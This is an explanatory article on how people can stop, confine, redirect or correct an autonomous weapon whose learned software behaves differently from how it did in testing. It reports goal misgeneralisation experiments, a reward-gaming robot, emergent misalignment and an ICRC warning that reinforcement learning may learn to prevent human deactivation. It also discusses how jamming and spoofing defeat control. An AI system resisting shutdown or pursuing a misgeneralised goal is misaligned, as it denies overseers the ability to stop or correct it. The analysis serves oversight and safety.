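# Regaining human control of an autonomous weapon whose behaviour has adapted

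## Autonomous weapons, learned software and what regaining control means

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that identifies, selects and engages targets by itself once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells. Most of these weapons follow rules that programmers wrote. A newer weapon may run on learned software, whose behaviour comes largely from numbers fitted to data or experience. Such a weapon may come to behave differently from how it did when its makers tested it. Its operators then have to stop it, and someone may later have to repair it and decide whether to trust it again. These tasks can require very different amounts of knowledge about what went wrong.

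### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In December 2025 the group provisionally agreed on the nearest thing to an international definition of these weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if a human sets the parameters of its targets.

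The group adopted a reworded version by consensus on 4 September 2026, which the legal scholar Aurel Sari examines in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The components now need only be "operating together", and the combination must be able to identify, select and lethally engage a target without an operator intervening. The wording is not law. A review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

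The September wording applies to a system based on what it can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated before the adoption that neither what a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. He also explained that personnel have chosen the targets if they pick out a particular enemy formation, but not if they name a class of objects and leave the system to find members of that class.

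The looser phrase "operating together" matters for control because it can cover a network of sensors, computers and launchers. Sari points out that in such a network, the node that spots a target and the node that fires may differ from one engagement to the next. If the network starts choosing the wrong targets, the software that changed could be in a sensor on another vehicle, well away from the launcher the operator is watching.

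Most existing autonomous weapons are much simpler. *Increasing complexity* (2023), by Kayser and Pletsch of the peace organisation PAX, describes the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, two air-defence systems that fire on incoming projectiles. Both stay in one position, close to their users, and their targets are narrowly defined as projectiles in the sky. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), adds two more types. Active protection systems defend tanks in much the same way. Some loitering weapons, a cross between a missile and a drone, circle over an area and attack radars whose radio signature matches one stored in advance. Operators supervised almost all of these weapons in real time and could divert or deactivate them.

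None of these definitions mentions learning. *Rolling text* and its successor cover both a weapon with a dozen hand-written rules and a weapon with a neural network. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises treaties and deployment norms for leaving out that distinction. The distinction matters a great deal for regaining control.

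### How learned software comes about

In a rule-based air-defence weapon, sensors detect an object and the program fires if the object's speed and trajectory fall within set ranges. Anyone who wants to know why the weapon fired can look up the ranges and compare them with the recorded track.

This method fails where nobody can state the rule. For example, no programmer can write pixel-level rules that distinguish a tank from a tractor at every angle and in every light, muddy or clean. So engineers collect examples, perhaps many thousands of labelled images, and a training program fits a model to them. The model is often a neural network, which takes in an image as a list of brightness values, multiplies and adds those values over many layers, and produces a score for "tank", "tractor" and so on. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights.

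At first the weights are random and the scores are worthless. The training program measures the error on a batch of examples, works out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

After many such steps, the scores become useful. The engineers chose the examples, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but training set the weights. There may be millions or billions of weights, and no single one can be read as a rule such as "tanks have turrets". A test shows how the network handles the test images, and the engineers have to extrapolate to any others.

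Software that must act as well as recognise can be trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. An engineer writes a reward function, which is a formula that scores results. The program tries actions, usually in a simulation, and adjusts its weights to favour those that scored well. The result is a policy, a mapping from situations to actions that is stored in the weights. The ICRC gives the example of a simulated six-legged robot whose reward function favoured walking with as little foot contact with the ground as possible. The robot learned to flip over and walk on its elbows, a gait that nobody had programmed but that fully satisfied the reward function because its feet never touched the ground.

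Training usually stops before the software goes into use, which leaves a frozen model whose weights no longer change. The alternative is learning in operation, where the weights or other learned settings keep changing during use. According to the ICRC, most civilian developers in 2019 kept training and use separate because combining them led to more errors and failures. The ICRC gives the example of a Microsoft chatbot that kept learning from the public and soon expressed extremist views.

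### Does any weapon in service learn in operation?

The public record does not settle whether any existing autonomous weapon learns in operation. The ICRC reported in 2019 that existing autonomous weapons generally used simple, rule-based software. It drew on a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count of 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Militaries had begun to apply machine learning to targeting, but the early examples advised human fighters and did not fire. The ICRC's list of existing types includes no weapon that learns in operation.

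That is decent evidence about 2019 but weak evidence about 2026. Kayser and Pletsch were already describing a move towards artificial intelligence and more complex target recognition in 2023. A learning function would also be hard to see from outside, because footage of a drone doesn't show its weights, and governments guard such details. When Turkey set out its terms for accepting the September 2026 report, its delegate said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript.

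Diplomats take the possibility seriously. *Rolling text* includes a measure to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning", but it does not identify a weapon that does this. There is good public evidence that autonomous weapons exist, and some evidence that learned software is entering them. The evidence here does not document a fielded weapon that rewrites its own weights during a mission, but it is too old and too limited to rule one out. A weapon's behaviour can also change after testing in ways other than learning in operation.

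### Who can see the change, and who can act on it

In a hypothetical case, a loitering munition patrols a stretch of coast, looking for air-defence radars. It recognises them with a neural network rather than a stored radio signature. In testing, it ignored the small navigation radars on fishing boats, but after a change to its learned settings, it has begun to treat those radars as targets.

Several people share responsibility for this weapon. The US Department of Defense defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", as Sari (2026) notes in a separate paper, but Kayser and Pletsch caution that "the user" of a weapon is really a group, with intelligence officers, legal advisers, commanders and operators each taking different decisions. Behind them stand the people who maintain, build and buy it. Arrangements vary between armed forces. A typical division of labour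 would look like this:

| Who | What they can see | What they can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator, who runs the munition during the mission | Its position, its status and perhaps the target it has selected | Its mode, area or task, or an abort, while the radio link holds |
| Commander, who decides on the attack | Intelligence, legal advice, reports from several operators | Whether, where and for how long anyone uses the munition |
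| Maintainer, who prepares and repairs it | Fault codes, software version, mission recordings | Parts, and the reloading of an approved software version |
| Software engineer, often at the manufacturer | Code, weights, training data, any recordings that come back | The weights and the code, with new tests to follow |
| Programme office, which buys and manages this type of weapon | Test reports, contracts, incidents across the whole fleet | Grounding the fleet, ordering a repair, approving a new version |

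Whether people can find out what changed depends on who is investigating and how long they have. The operator can act within seconds but sees almost nothing of the software. The engineer, who can inspect the software, may not hear about the fishing boats until weeks later.

### Predicting, understanding and explaining

People who say that nobody understands a weapon with learned software can mean several things. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes predictability from understandability. An artificial intelligence system is predictable to the extent that it does what people expect, and understandable to the extent that people can make sense of why it behaves as it does. UNIDIR's press release, *Mystery Machines* (2020), noted that both terms were still considerably ambiguous in the debate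 over autonomous weapons.

The ICRC further divides predictability into a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system works, and a broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it in particular circumstances. The narrow sense is close to Holland Michel's understandability. A landmine is predictable in the narrow sense, since it explodes when enough weight presses on it, but not in the broad sense, because the person who lays it cannot know who will step there or when. The ICRC treats reliability, a measure of how often a system fails, as a separate concept.

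An explanation is narrower than understanding because it accounts for one particular output, such as why the munition turned towards this boat at this moment. According to Kayser and Pletsch, users need to predict the effects of an attack beforehand to judge whether it is lawful, and explain them afterwards so that someone can answer for them. A July 2026 draft of the UN text also kept such terms distinct. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

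An operator who has flown the munition two hundred times may predict its behaviour very well without knowing how its network works. Kayser and Pletsch think this can be enough. They compare it to driving, where a driver need not understand combustion but must know what the pedals do. They call this kind of knowledge functional understanding, and for a weapon it includes knowing what will trigger the use of force.

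This kind of knowledge has limits even when the weapon has not changed. UNIDIR (2021) warned that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in the field exactly as they did in testing, and that some of their failures will be impossible to predict. An adaptation is a lasting or mission-long change in how the weapon responds to the same situation, produced by its own learning, memory or updating. It makes this knowledge even less reliable, because the operator's two hundred flights then show how the munition used to behave. Once the track record is no longer a guide, people have more reason to want the other kind of knowledge, about what goes on inside the weapon, which is the harder kind to get with learned software.

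### Four degrees of regained control

"Regaining control" of the munition could mean any of the following.

**Stopping** means ending the operation. The operator sends an abort command, and the munition breaks off and comes down in the sea or destroys itself. *Rolling text* calls for something close to this, either timely deactivation or a built-in mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, and the command has to arrive and work while the attack can still be called off. Stopping does not require correcting how the munition classifies fishing boats.

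**Confining** means limiting where and when the weapon acts. The commander lets the munition continue, but only for twenty minutes and only over a strip of land with no boats. The munition would still attack a fishing boat if it met one. *Rolling text* also lists such limits, on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. To set them well, the commander needs a rough idea of where the new behaviour does harm.

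**Redirecting** means giving the weapon a new task. For example, the operator tells the munition to stop hunting radars and instead circle a road junction and send back pictures. Redirecting is more demanding than stopping because the munition must carry out the new task properly, possibly using some of the same learned software that went wrong on the old one.

**Correcting** means restoring the intended behaviour, so that the munition again attacks air-defence radars and leaves fishing boats alone. Engineers might retrain the network or try a rollback, which replaces the current software with an earlier saved version. Either way, someone has to establish that the repair worked, including in untested situations. *Rolling text* would have states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, and a correction could easily be such a modification.

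### The worry as an argument

With these terms in place, the case for pessimism about such weapons takes four lines:

1. The weapon's behaviour has adapted.
2. Regaining control requires knowing what changed.
3. Engineers cannot find out what changed.
4. So nobody can regain control.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "control" means the same thing throughout. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which may hold for some degrees of control but not for others.

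Stopping the weapon seems to require the least understanding of why its behaviour changed. A driver whose engine is racing can switch off the ignition without knowing the cause, and an operator who sees the munition turn towards a fishing boat can probably abort the attack without knowing why it turned. However, the change might also have affected how the weapon responds to the abort command. The ICRC lists this among the risks of reinforcement learning, where a program may learn to prevent a human from deactivating it.

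The premise is much more plausible for correcting the weapon. Engineers who do not know why the munition began to attack fishing boats may stop those attacks but leave it ready to attack lighthouses. A rollback might still succeed without a diagnosis if the fault lay entirely in the software it replaced.

Confining and redirecting fall somewhere between. The people involved may not need to know what changed, but they do need to know that the munition still stays inside its boundary, for example, or still flies to the point it receives. This requires less knowledge than a full diagnosis, and designers can reduce the requirement further by keeping those functions out of the learned software.

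The third premise is also ambiguous, because "cannot find out" could mean never or not in time. An engineer with the recovered munition, its recordings and six months to study them is far more likely to find out than one on the telephone to an operator whose munition is four minutes from a boat.

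## How a weapon's behaviour can change after testing

An operator who watches a munition turn towards a fishing boat can't tell whether its behaviour has adapted through learning. The argument for pessimism assumes that it has, but the munition may be working exactly as it did in testing, in surroundings that nobody tested. It may also be damaged, jammed or running a recent software update.

It helps to write down what the munition's behaviour depends on:

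action = f(sensor readings, memory, learned settings)

Here f is the program code. The sensor readings include any radio messages the weapon receives. Memory is whatever the software has stored since the mission began. The learned settings are the weights and any other numbers fitted to data, such as the score an object must reach before the munition attacks it. A change in any of these can change the action, but only changes that come from the weapon's own learning, memory or updating are adaptation in the strict sense.

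### A frozen model in new surroundings

In the simplest case, the weapon behaves differently because its sensors now deliver readings unlike the training data, which is called distribution shift. This is not adaptation, because nothing inside the weapon, including its weights, has changed since the engineers tested it. It would behave as before if someone took it back to the test range.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* calls the weakness that distribution shift exposes "brittleness". A model's performance can fall quickly outside its training data, even when the inputs differ only in ways a person would expect not to matter. In one of the paper's scenarios, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

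An enemy can also cause the shift on purpose. In 2026 Russian forces began painting zebra stripes on military trucks, apparently to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", although a human can still easily recognise them. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from his laboratory, RNL, adds that people were still flying the drones remotely, which presumably limits the stripes' effect for now. Both accounts rely on expert judgement about how such models behave, not on measured detection rates for striped trucks.

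*Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, by West, Keene and colleagues, describes an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes. The system's training data had no examples of people moving like that.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong aim

Under distribution shift, when the surroundings differ from those in training, software can keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, known as goal misgeneralisation. The paper distinguishes it from a capability failure, in which the software blunders about or gets stuck. Under its formal definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralisation in new surroundings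 if it earns little of the intended reward and the paths it takes are more probable on the assumption that it is pursuing some goal than on the assumption that it has none.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which was always at the far right during training. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and ran the trained agent without further training. It generally went past the coin and skilfully reached the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent could earn full reward by learning either, and going right appears to be easier to learn.

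Agents in other games behaved similarly. One had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent was trained in mazes where keys were scarce, and it earned points only for opening chests. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worth nothing.

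A simple success rate can hide this kind of failure, because an agent that pays no attention to the coin will often run into it by accident. In a later study of the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%.

More varied training helps. Langosco's team found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. However, the experimenters knew what to vary because they had planted the misleading pattern themselves, whereas a weapon's designers may not know. Suppose that every air-defence radar in the munition's simulated training stood on the highest ground nearby.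 A policy of flying to the highest transmitter would pass every test, but at sea it could send the munition to a fishing boat with a transmitter on its mast.

These experiments used small networks in toy games, so they show that the failure is possible but not how often it would happen in a weapon. They also involved no learning after training, except for a second agent in the 2023 study. That agent kept learning in the altered levels without receiving any reward information there, and it went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. So further learning can correct a wrong aim, though it can also produce one.

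### Memory within a mission

A weapon's behaviour can change even when its neural network's weights are frozen, because the software may retain information as it runs. It may keep a map, a list of objects it is tracking or a running estimate of the background radio noise. Some neural networks also have an internal state that persists between inputs.

Suppose the munition passes a boat moored beside an air-defence site and stores a track for it, marked as suspicious. Forty minutes later it encounters the boat at sea. The munition ignored the boat's type of radar signal in testing, but the suspicious marking now raises the score above the threshold. This counts as adaptation because the stored track changes how the munition responds to the same boat. The munition's weights do not change, and the effect lasts only until the mission ends or someone restarts the software. Restarting also erases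 the evidence unless a recorder has copied the memory.

### Learning in operation: an example with one number

Learning in operation changes the settings themselves. A single setting is enough to show how this can go wrong.

Suppose all the munitions on this coast share one engagement threshold, the score that an object must reach before a munition attacks it. The threshold starts at 0.80. The designers know that spray and worn sensors lower every score, so they let the threshold follow the scores of past successes. After each engagement that counts as a success, a ground station applies this rule:

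new threshold = threshold + 0.1 × (score − 0.05 − threshold)

In words, the threshold moves a tenth of the way towards a point 0.05 below the latest successful score. This works well in testing. If the air-defence radars on the range all score 0.90, the threshold rises from 0.80 towards 0.85, and the munitions become slightly more selective.

Real air-defence radars turn out to be rare on the coast, and most of what the munitions find is borderline. Suppose each object they engage scores exactly at the threshold. The bracket then equals −0.05, and the threshold falls by 0.005 each time:

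| Engagements so far | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.795 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.70 |
| 36 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.60 |

A fishing boat whose radar scores 0.62 is safe at the start but becomes a target after 36 engagements, even though the code has not changed and the recognition network still gives the boat the same score as in testing. Each step is too small to trigger an alarm set to catch jumps of 0.01.

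The system can record mistaken attacks as successes. Suppose the ground station records a success whenever the target's radar goes quiet. A fishing boat's radar also goes quiet when a munition hits it, so every mistaken attack counts as evidence for lowering the threshold. No results favour raising it, because the munitions never attack objects below the threshold, so the system gets no data on them.

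The threshold tends to fall whenever the engaged objects score, on average, less than 0.05 above it. Scores exactly at the threshold are the worst case.

This drift would be easy to find by comparing the current threshold of 0.60 with the tested 0.80, and anyone who found it could restore the old number. If the weapon had instead adjusted the weights of its recognition network, a similar drift could be spread over millions of numbers, none of which is labelled as a threshold.

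### New skills and lost ones

A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so training it on a new task can overwrite what it learned for an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model controlling physical robot arms retained earlier tasks as it learned new ones. They started with a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained it on five one-armed tasks in succession, using 500 human demonstrations of each, and scored every task from 0 to 100 by how much of it the robot completed. After the fifth task, the average score was 31.4, against a baseline of 86.9. The first task had fallen to 20 and the second to 0, but the newest scored 85, so testing only that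 task would have missed the losses. A series of two-armed tasks produced similar results.

The researchers reduced forgetting by mixing old demonstrations into the new training, a method called experience replay, and the average rose to 97.2. Keeping about 2% of the old demonstrations was enough to prevent almost all the forgetting, provided that training used them often enough. When only 5% of training batches were drawn from old demonstrations, scores on earlier tasks still fell by about 21 points on average.

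The results in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) are closer to those above than the titles suggest. In its simulated experiments, with 2% of the old data available for replay, success rates on earlier tasks fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points in large pretrained models and by 40 to 50 in small models trained from scratch. With no replay, the large models' success rates fell by about 70 to 75 points on one set of tasks. Zhu and colleagues suspect that simulated tasks understate the problem, partly because pretrained models may already have been trained on similar ones.

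In the simulated experiments, a little further training brought back skills that had seemed lost, so the networks had evidently kept much of the underlying knowledge. This could help engineers restore a weapon's old behaviour. It also suggests, though the experiments did not test this, that an unwanted behaviour may survive in the weights after retraining appears to have removed it.

The munition's ability to ignore fishing boats is learned. If it kept learning during several weeks over mountains, with no boats in its new data, it could lose that ability while improving at everything its operators happened to be checking. Replay would probably help, but the weapon would need access to the old examples. The robots in these experiments are an imperfect guide, because engineers chose their data and ran each stage of their training, and a weapon that learns in operation would not have that supervision.

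### Why armed forces want weapons that change

Keeping every weapon frozen makes it harder to respond to an enemy that keeps changing. A frozen recognition model must deal with new paint, decoys and tactics using only what it learned from last year's images, and a fixed radio link is easier for the enemy to jam.

West and colleagues make this case for the Australian Army. They want armed forces to be able to update such systems, ideally within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation. In their main example, from mid-2022, Russian camouflage and decoys had begun to defeat the object recognition on small Ukrainian drones. Soldiers sent new images to volunteer technicians, who retrained the model and restored detection with a software patch within days. In another example, jamming disabled the control links of robotic vehicles during a NATO exercise, and technicians fitted alternative radios and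 an optical link overnight.

Both of these changes took place between engagements. West and colleagues consider adaptation during contact with the enemy unrealistic with current technology. They propose that people retrain and update the weapons instead, which still counts as adaptation if the updated weapon responds differently to the same situation. An update replaces the old file of weights or code with a new one, which leaves a clear trace, at least where someone keeps track of versions. West and colleagues warn that improvised patches can leave supposedly identical systems with different configurations, so an operator's experience with one drone may be a poor guide to the next.

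Sources from 2025 and 2026 describe drones changing every few weeks or months. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainian and Australian participants, describes innovation cycles measured in weeks. In 2023, small Ukrainian attack drones mostly used radio bands around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and digital links that hop between frequencies had increasingly replaced analogue ones. *Unshackling Training with Drones in the Army*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, reported that drones were receiving updates every few months and sometimes within weeks, faster than the British system could certify them. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* gives a similar interval and reports the Ukrainian military's warning that it needs even faster innovation.

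Russia is changing its drones too. Officials and experts say in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) that Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed attack drone. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, so they depend less on satellite signals.

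Much of this is new hardware or ordinary code. There is less public evidence about how often anyone retrains target recognition. The 2022 patch is one case, and a spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was "continuously adapting" to new Russian camouflage but declined to give specifics. Humphreys expects a cycle in which one side retrains its model on thousands of images of the new paint and the other side then repaints. That cycle may already have begun, since a truck with black-and-white swirls appeared soon after the zebra stripes.

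Combat may supply the training data. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that analysts warn Russia's recent daytime raids serve to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. She also reports that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. These reports do not establish that a drone changed its own weights in flight. New behaviour is far better documented in weapons that people change between missions than in weapons that change themselves, and proposals to forbid self-modification would still allow people to make such changes.

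Retraining also carries risks. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not also detect school buses. Paint helps distinguish army trucks from civilian ones, and both use the roads that Ukrainian drones patrol. A model that learns to ignore paint to recognise striped trucks may become worse at telling the two apart. Retraining can also have less obvious effects. In language models, narrow retraining has sometimes caused broad misbehaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

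### Other machines, jamming, damage and tampering

A group of weapons can behave in a way that no single member did in testing. Suppose each munition reports every object that scores above 0.70 to its neighbours, and each report adds 0.05 to the receiver's own score for that object. A lone munition with an attack threshold of 0.80 would not attack a fishing boat that scores 0.72. If two neighbours report the same boat, its score rises to 0.82 and the munition attacks. None of the three has adapted, because each would have done the same in testing if it had received the same messages. To reconstruct the attack, investigators would need message logs from all three munitions, timed by synchronised clocks.

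Changes in a weapon's behaviour after testing are so far mostly a future concern. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study of military technology in Ukraine, found limited teaming between humans and machines rather than large autonomous swarms.

The effects of jamming are much better documented. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Accuracy fell because the signals the shells relied on were disrupted, not because the shells had learned anything. The same study describes spoofing, in which an enemy transmits false coordinates. Spoofing could defeat the commander's attempt to confine the munition to a strip of land, since the munition would apply the boundary correctly but to the wrong position.

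Jamming can also make a weapon that is working as designed appear to ignore commands. On some Ukrainian drones, a pilot selects a target on the screen and simple machine vision tracks it. The Kyiv Independent describes how such a drone keeps flying at the target after interference breaks the connection. If the pilot then tries to call off the attack, the drone doesn't receive the command, which looks the same to the pilot as a drone that has stopped responding to commands.

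Damage has similar effects. A cracked lens or a bent antenna changes the readings that reach the software, so the weapon responds differently to the same scene without having learned anything. If someone secretly replaces the weights, that isn't adaptation in the strict sense either. The distinction is less clear if the weapon learns in operation and an enemy feeds it misleading experiences, because the enemy supplies the examples but the weapon's own learning produces the change.

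### What the operator sees

All of these causes could send the munition towards the same fishing boat:

| Cause | How it could lead to the boat | Trace it may leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution shift | The boat carries a new type of radar, unlike anything in the training data | Unchanged software, with sensor recordings that differ from the training data |
| Memory within a mission | A stored track marks the boat as suspicious | The contents of memory, if a recorder saved them |
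| Learning in operation | The threshold has drifted from 0.80 to 0.60 | Settings that differ from the tested ones, and perhaps a log of each step |
| Update between missions | The retrained network no longer ignores fishing radars | A new version number, and the old version in an archive |
| Other machines | Reports from neighbours raise the boat's score | Message logs on several machines |
| Jamming, damage or tampering | False coordinates place the munition over land, where it may attack | Receiver logs, broken parts, or software that does not match the approved copy |

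The operator's screen could look the same in all six cases. Most of the traces are on the munition, where an impact may destroy them, or on other machines that the operator cannot inspect during the mission.

Someone with access to the weapon's software could narrow the list of possible causes by comparing the software with the approved copy. A difference would suggest learning, an update or tampering, while a match would leave distribution shift, memory, other machines, jamming and physical damage. Causes can also combine. Jamming might push the munition off course into waters unlike those in its training data, where it attacks the wrong boats. A learning rule might then count those attacks as successes and alter a threshold. The altered threshold would be evidence of learning in operation, but restoring it would not stop the jamming that led to the change.

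## Noticing the change and intervening in time

Even if an operator can call off an attack without diagnosing what went wrong, they still have to realise that the attack is a mistake, and the order has to reach the munition in time. Accidents with much simpler weapons show why both are harder than they sound.

### The time budget

An intervention has five steps. Someone notices something odd, judges that it is a mistake and not merely an unusual target, and decides to act. The command then travels to the weapon, and the weapon carries it out. The intervention succeeds only if

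notice + judge + decide + transmit + take effect < time left before the point of no return

The time available to intervene runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. That first sign may come weeks after the weapon's behaviour changed.

The figures below are illustrative and given in seconds. The air-defence battery is in automatic mode and will launch 15 seconds after it classifies a track as hostile. The loitering munition will search for another 20 minutes and then dive for 10 seconds. It can no longer pull away in the last 2 seconds of the dive.

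| Step | Air defence, before launch | Loitering munition, searching | Loitering munition, diving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | 4 | 30 | 2 |
| Judge | 8 | 60 | 3 |
| Decide | 3 | 45 | 2 |
| Transmit | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Take effect | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **17** | **145** | **9** |
| **Time left** | **15** | **1,200** | **8** |

The air-defence crew is two seconds too slow. The twenty-minute search gives the munition's operator plenty of time to intervene, but only if something looks wrong before the dive. A munition that has begun to treat fishing radars as targets may fly exactly the same search pattern as before. If the dive is the first sign of the change, the operator has eight seconds to intervene.

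Designers can delay the point of no return. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system can abort an interceptor in flight. If the crew in the table could abort for ten seconds after launch, it would have eight seconds to spare. The munition could also report its selected target and circle for 30 seconds before diving. Some attacks would then fail because radars switch off and vehicles drive away during the delay. A battery facing an incoming missile can't wait at all.

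Timely intervention also depends on what the weapon reports. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), by the British organisation Article 36, proposes that legal reviews of new weapons consider what information a weapon can send back, whether it is enough for a commander to judge if the operation should continue, and whether the commander can deactivate the weapon or change its parameters after activation. A munition that transmits only its position and a status light would do badly on the first two points, even if its abort command worked perfectly.

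Deciding can take far longer than three seconds. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. People on the ship, not an autonomous weapon, chose to fire, but others still had to stop a mistaken attack. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that a legal officer with the strike group noticed friendly markings on a track that the Navy had taken for a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

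An armed force can intervene faster if it lets the operator abort without asking anyone for permission. A mistaken abort usually does less harm than a mistaken attack, though not when it stops the weapon from intercepting a missile heading for a ship.

### When the weapon hears nothing

The transmission step requires a working radio link. Jamming, terrain or a broken antenna can cut the link, and the operator then cannot stop, confine or redirect the munition. Its behaviour then depends on how its designers chose to make it respond to a lost link.

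If a munition carries on when it receives no signal from its operator, as the Ukrainian drones described earlier do, the operator loses control in exactly the conditions where surprises are likely. If it breaks off instead, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. This is a serious drawback for a weapon that targets air-defence radars, since jammers often protect the same sites.

A middle course is to let the munition keep flying but not start an attack. It might circle, spend five minutes trying to restore the link and, if that fails, ditch in the sea. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues report in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) that some existing autonomous weapons have fail-safe mechanisms that deactivate them, cancel the mission or make them self-destruct in situations outside their programming.

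The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive required that certain semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, after losing communications, engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. Such a weapon could still finish an attack on a radar that a person had picked out. The rule did not cover weapons designed to find their own targets. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has since replaced that directive.

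The weapon also has to detect that the link is down. Commonly, the operator's station sends a short "still here" message at regular intervals. Suppose it sends one every five seconds and the weapon breaks off after missing three in a row. If one message in ten fails at random, the chance that any three consecutive messages all fail is one in a thousand. A 40-minute search involves 480 messages, so the weapon has roughly a one-in-three chance of breaking off at some point even though the link is working. Waiting for five missed messages cuts that chance to about 0.4%, but the weapon then takes about 25 seconds to react.

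Neither setting helps during a ten-second dive. The designers would need a separate rule for that, such as requiring a fresh message within the last second or two before the munition commits itself. Real interference tends to come in bursts, which makes long runs of missed messages more common than this calculation assumes.

### Why results reveal a change too late

Even with a perfect link, somebody has to notice the change. One bad attack is weak evidence of a change, because a weapon that works as tested also makes mistakes. Suppose 1% of a fleet's engagements were wrong in testing and the rate has now risen to 5%. The programme office, which sees results from the whole fleet, wants to detect the rise as early as it can.

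A standard tool for this is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. It keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each result moves the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at the 5% rate than at the 1% rate:

wrong engagement: ln(0.05 / 0.01) = +1.609

correct engagement: ln(0.95 / 0.99) = −0.0412

The score never falls below zero, so a long good record can't hide a recent change. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold, which is ln 100 (about 4.6) here. From a score of zero, three wrong engagements trigger the alarm if no more than five correct ones come between them, and four trigger it if no more than 44 do.

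Once the true rate is 5%, the score rises on average by

0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 ≈ 0.041

per engagement. The alarm therefore takes about 4.6 / 0.041, or roughly 110 engagements. By then the fleet has made five or six wrong attacks. If it fires ten munitions a week, the change has gone undetected for about eleven weeks.

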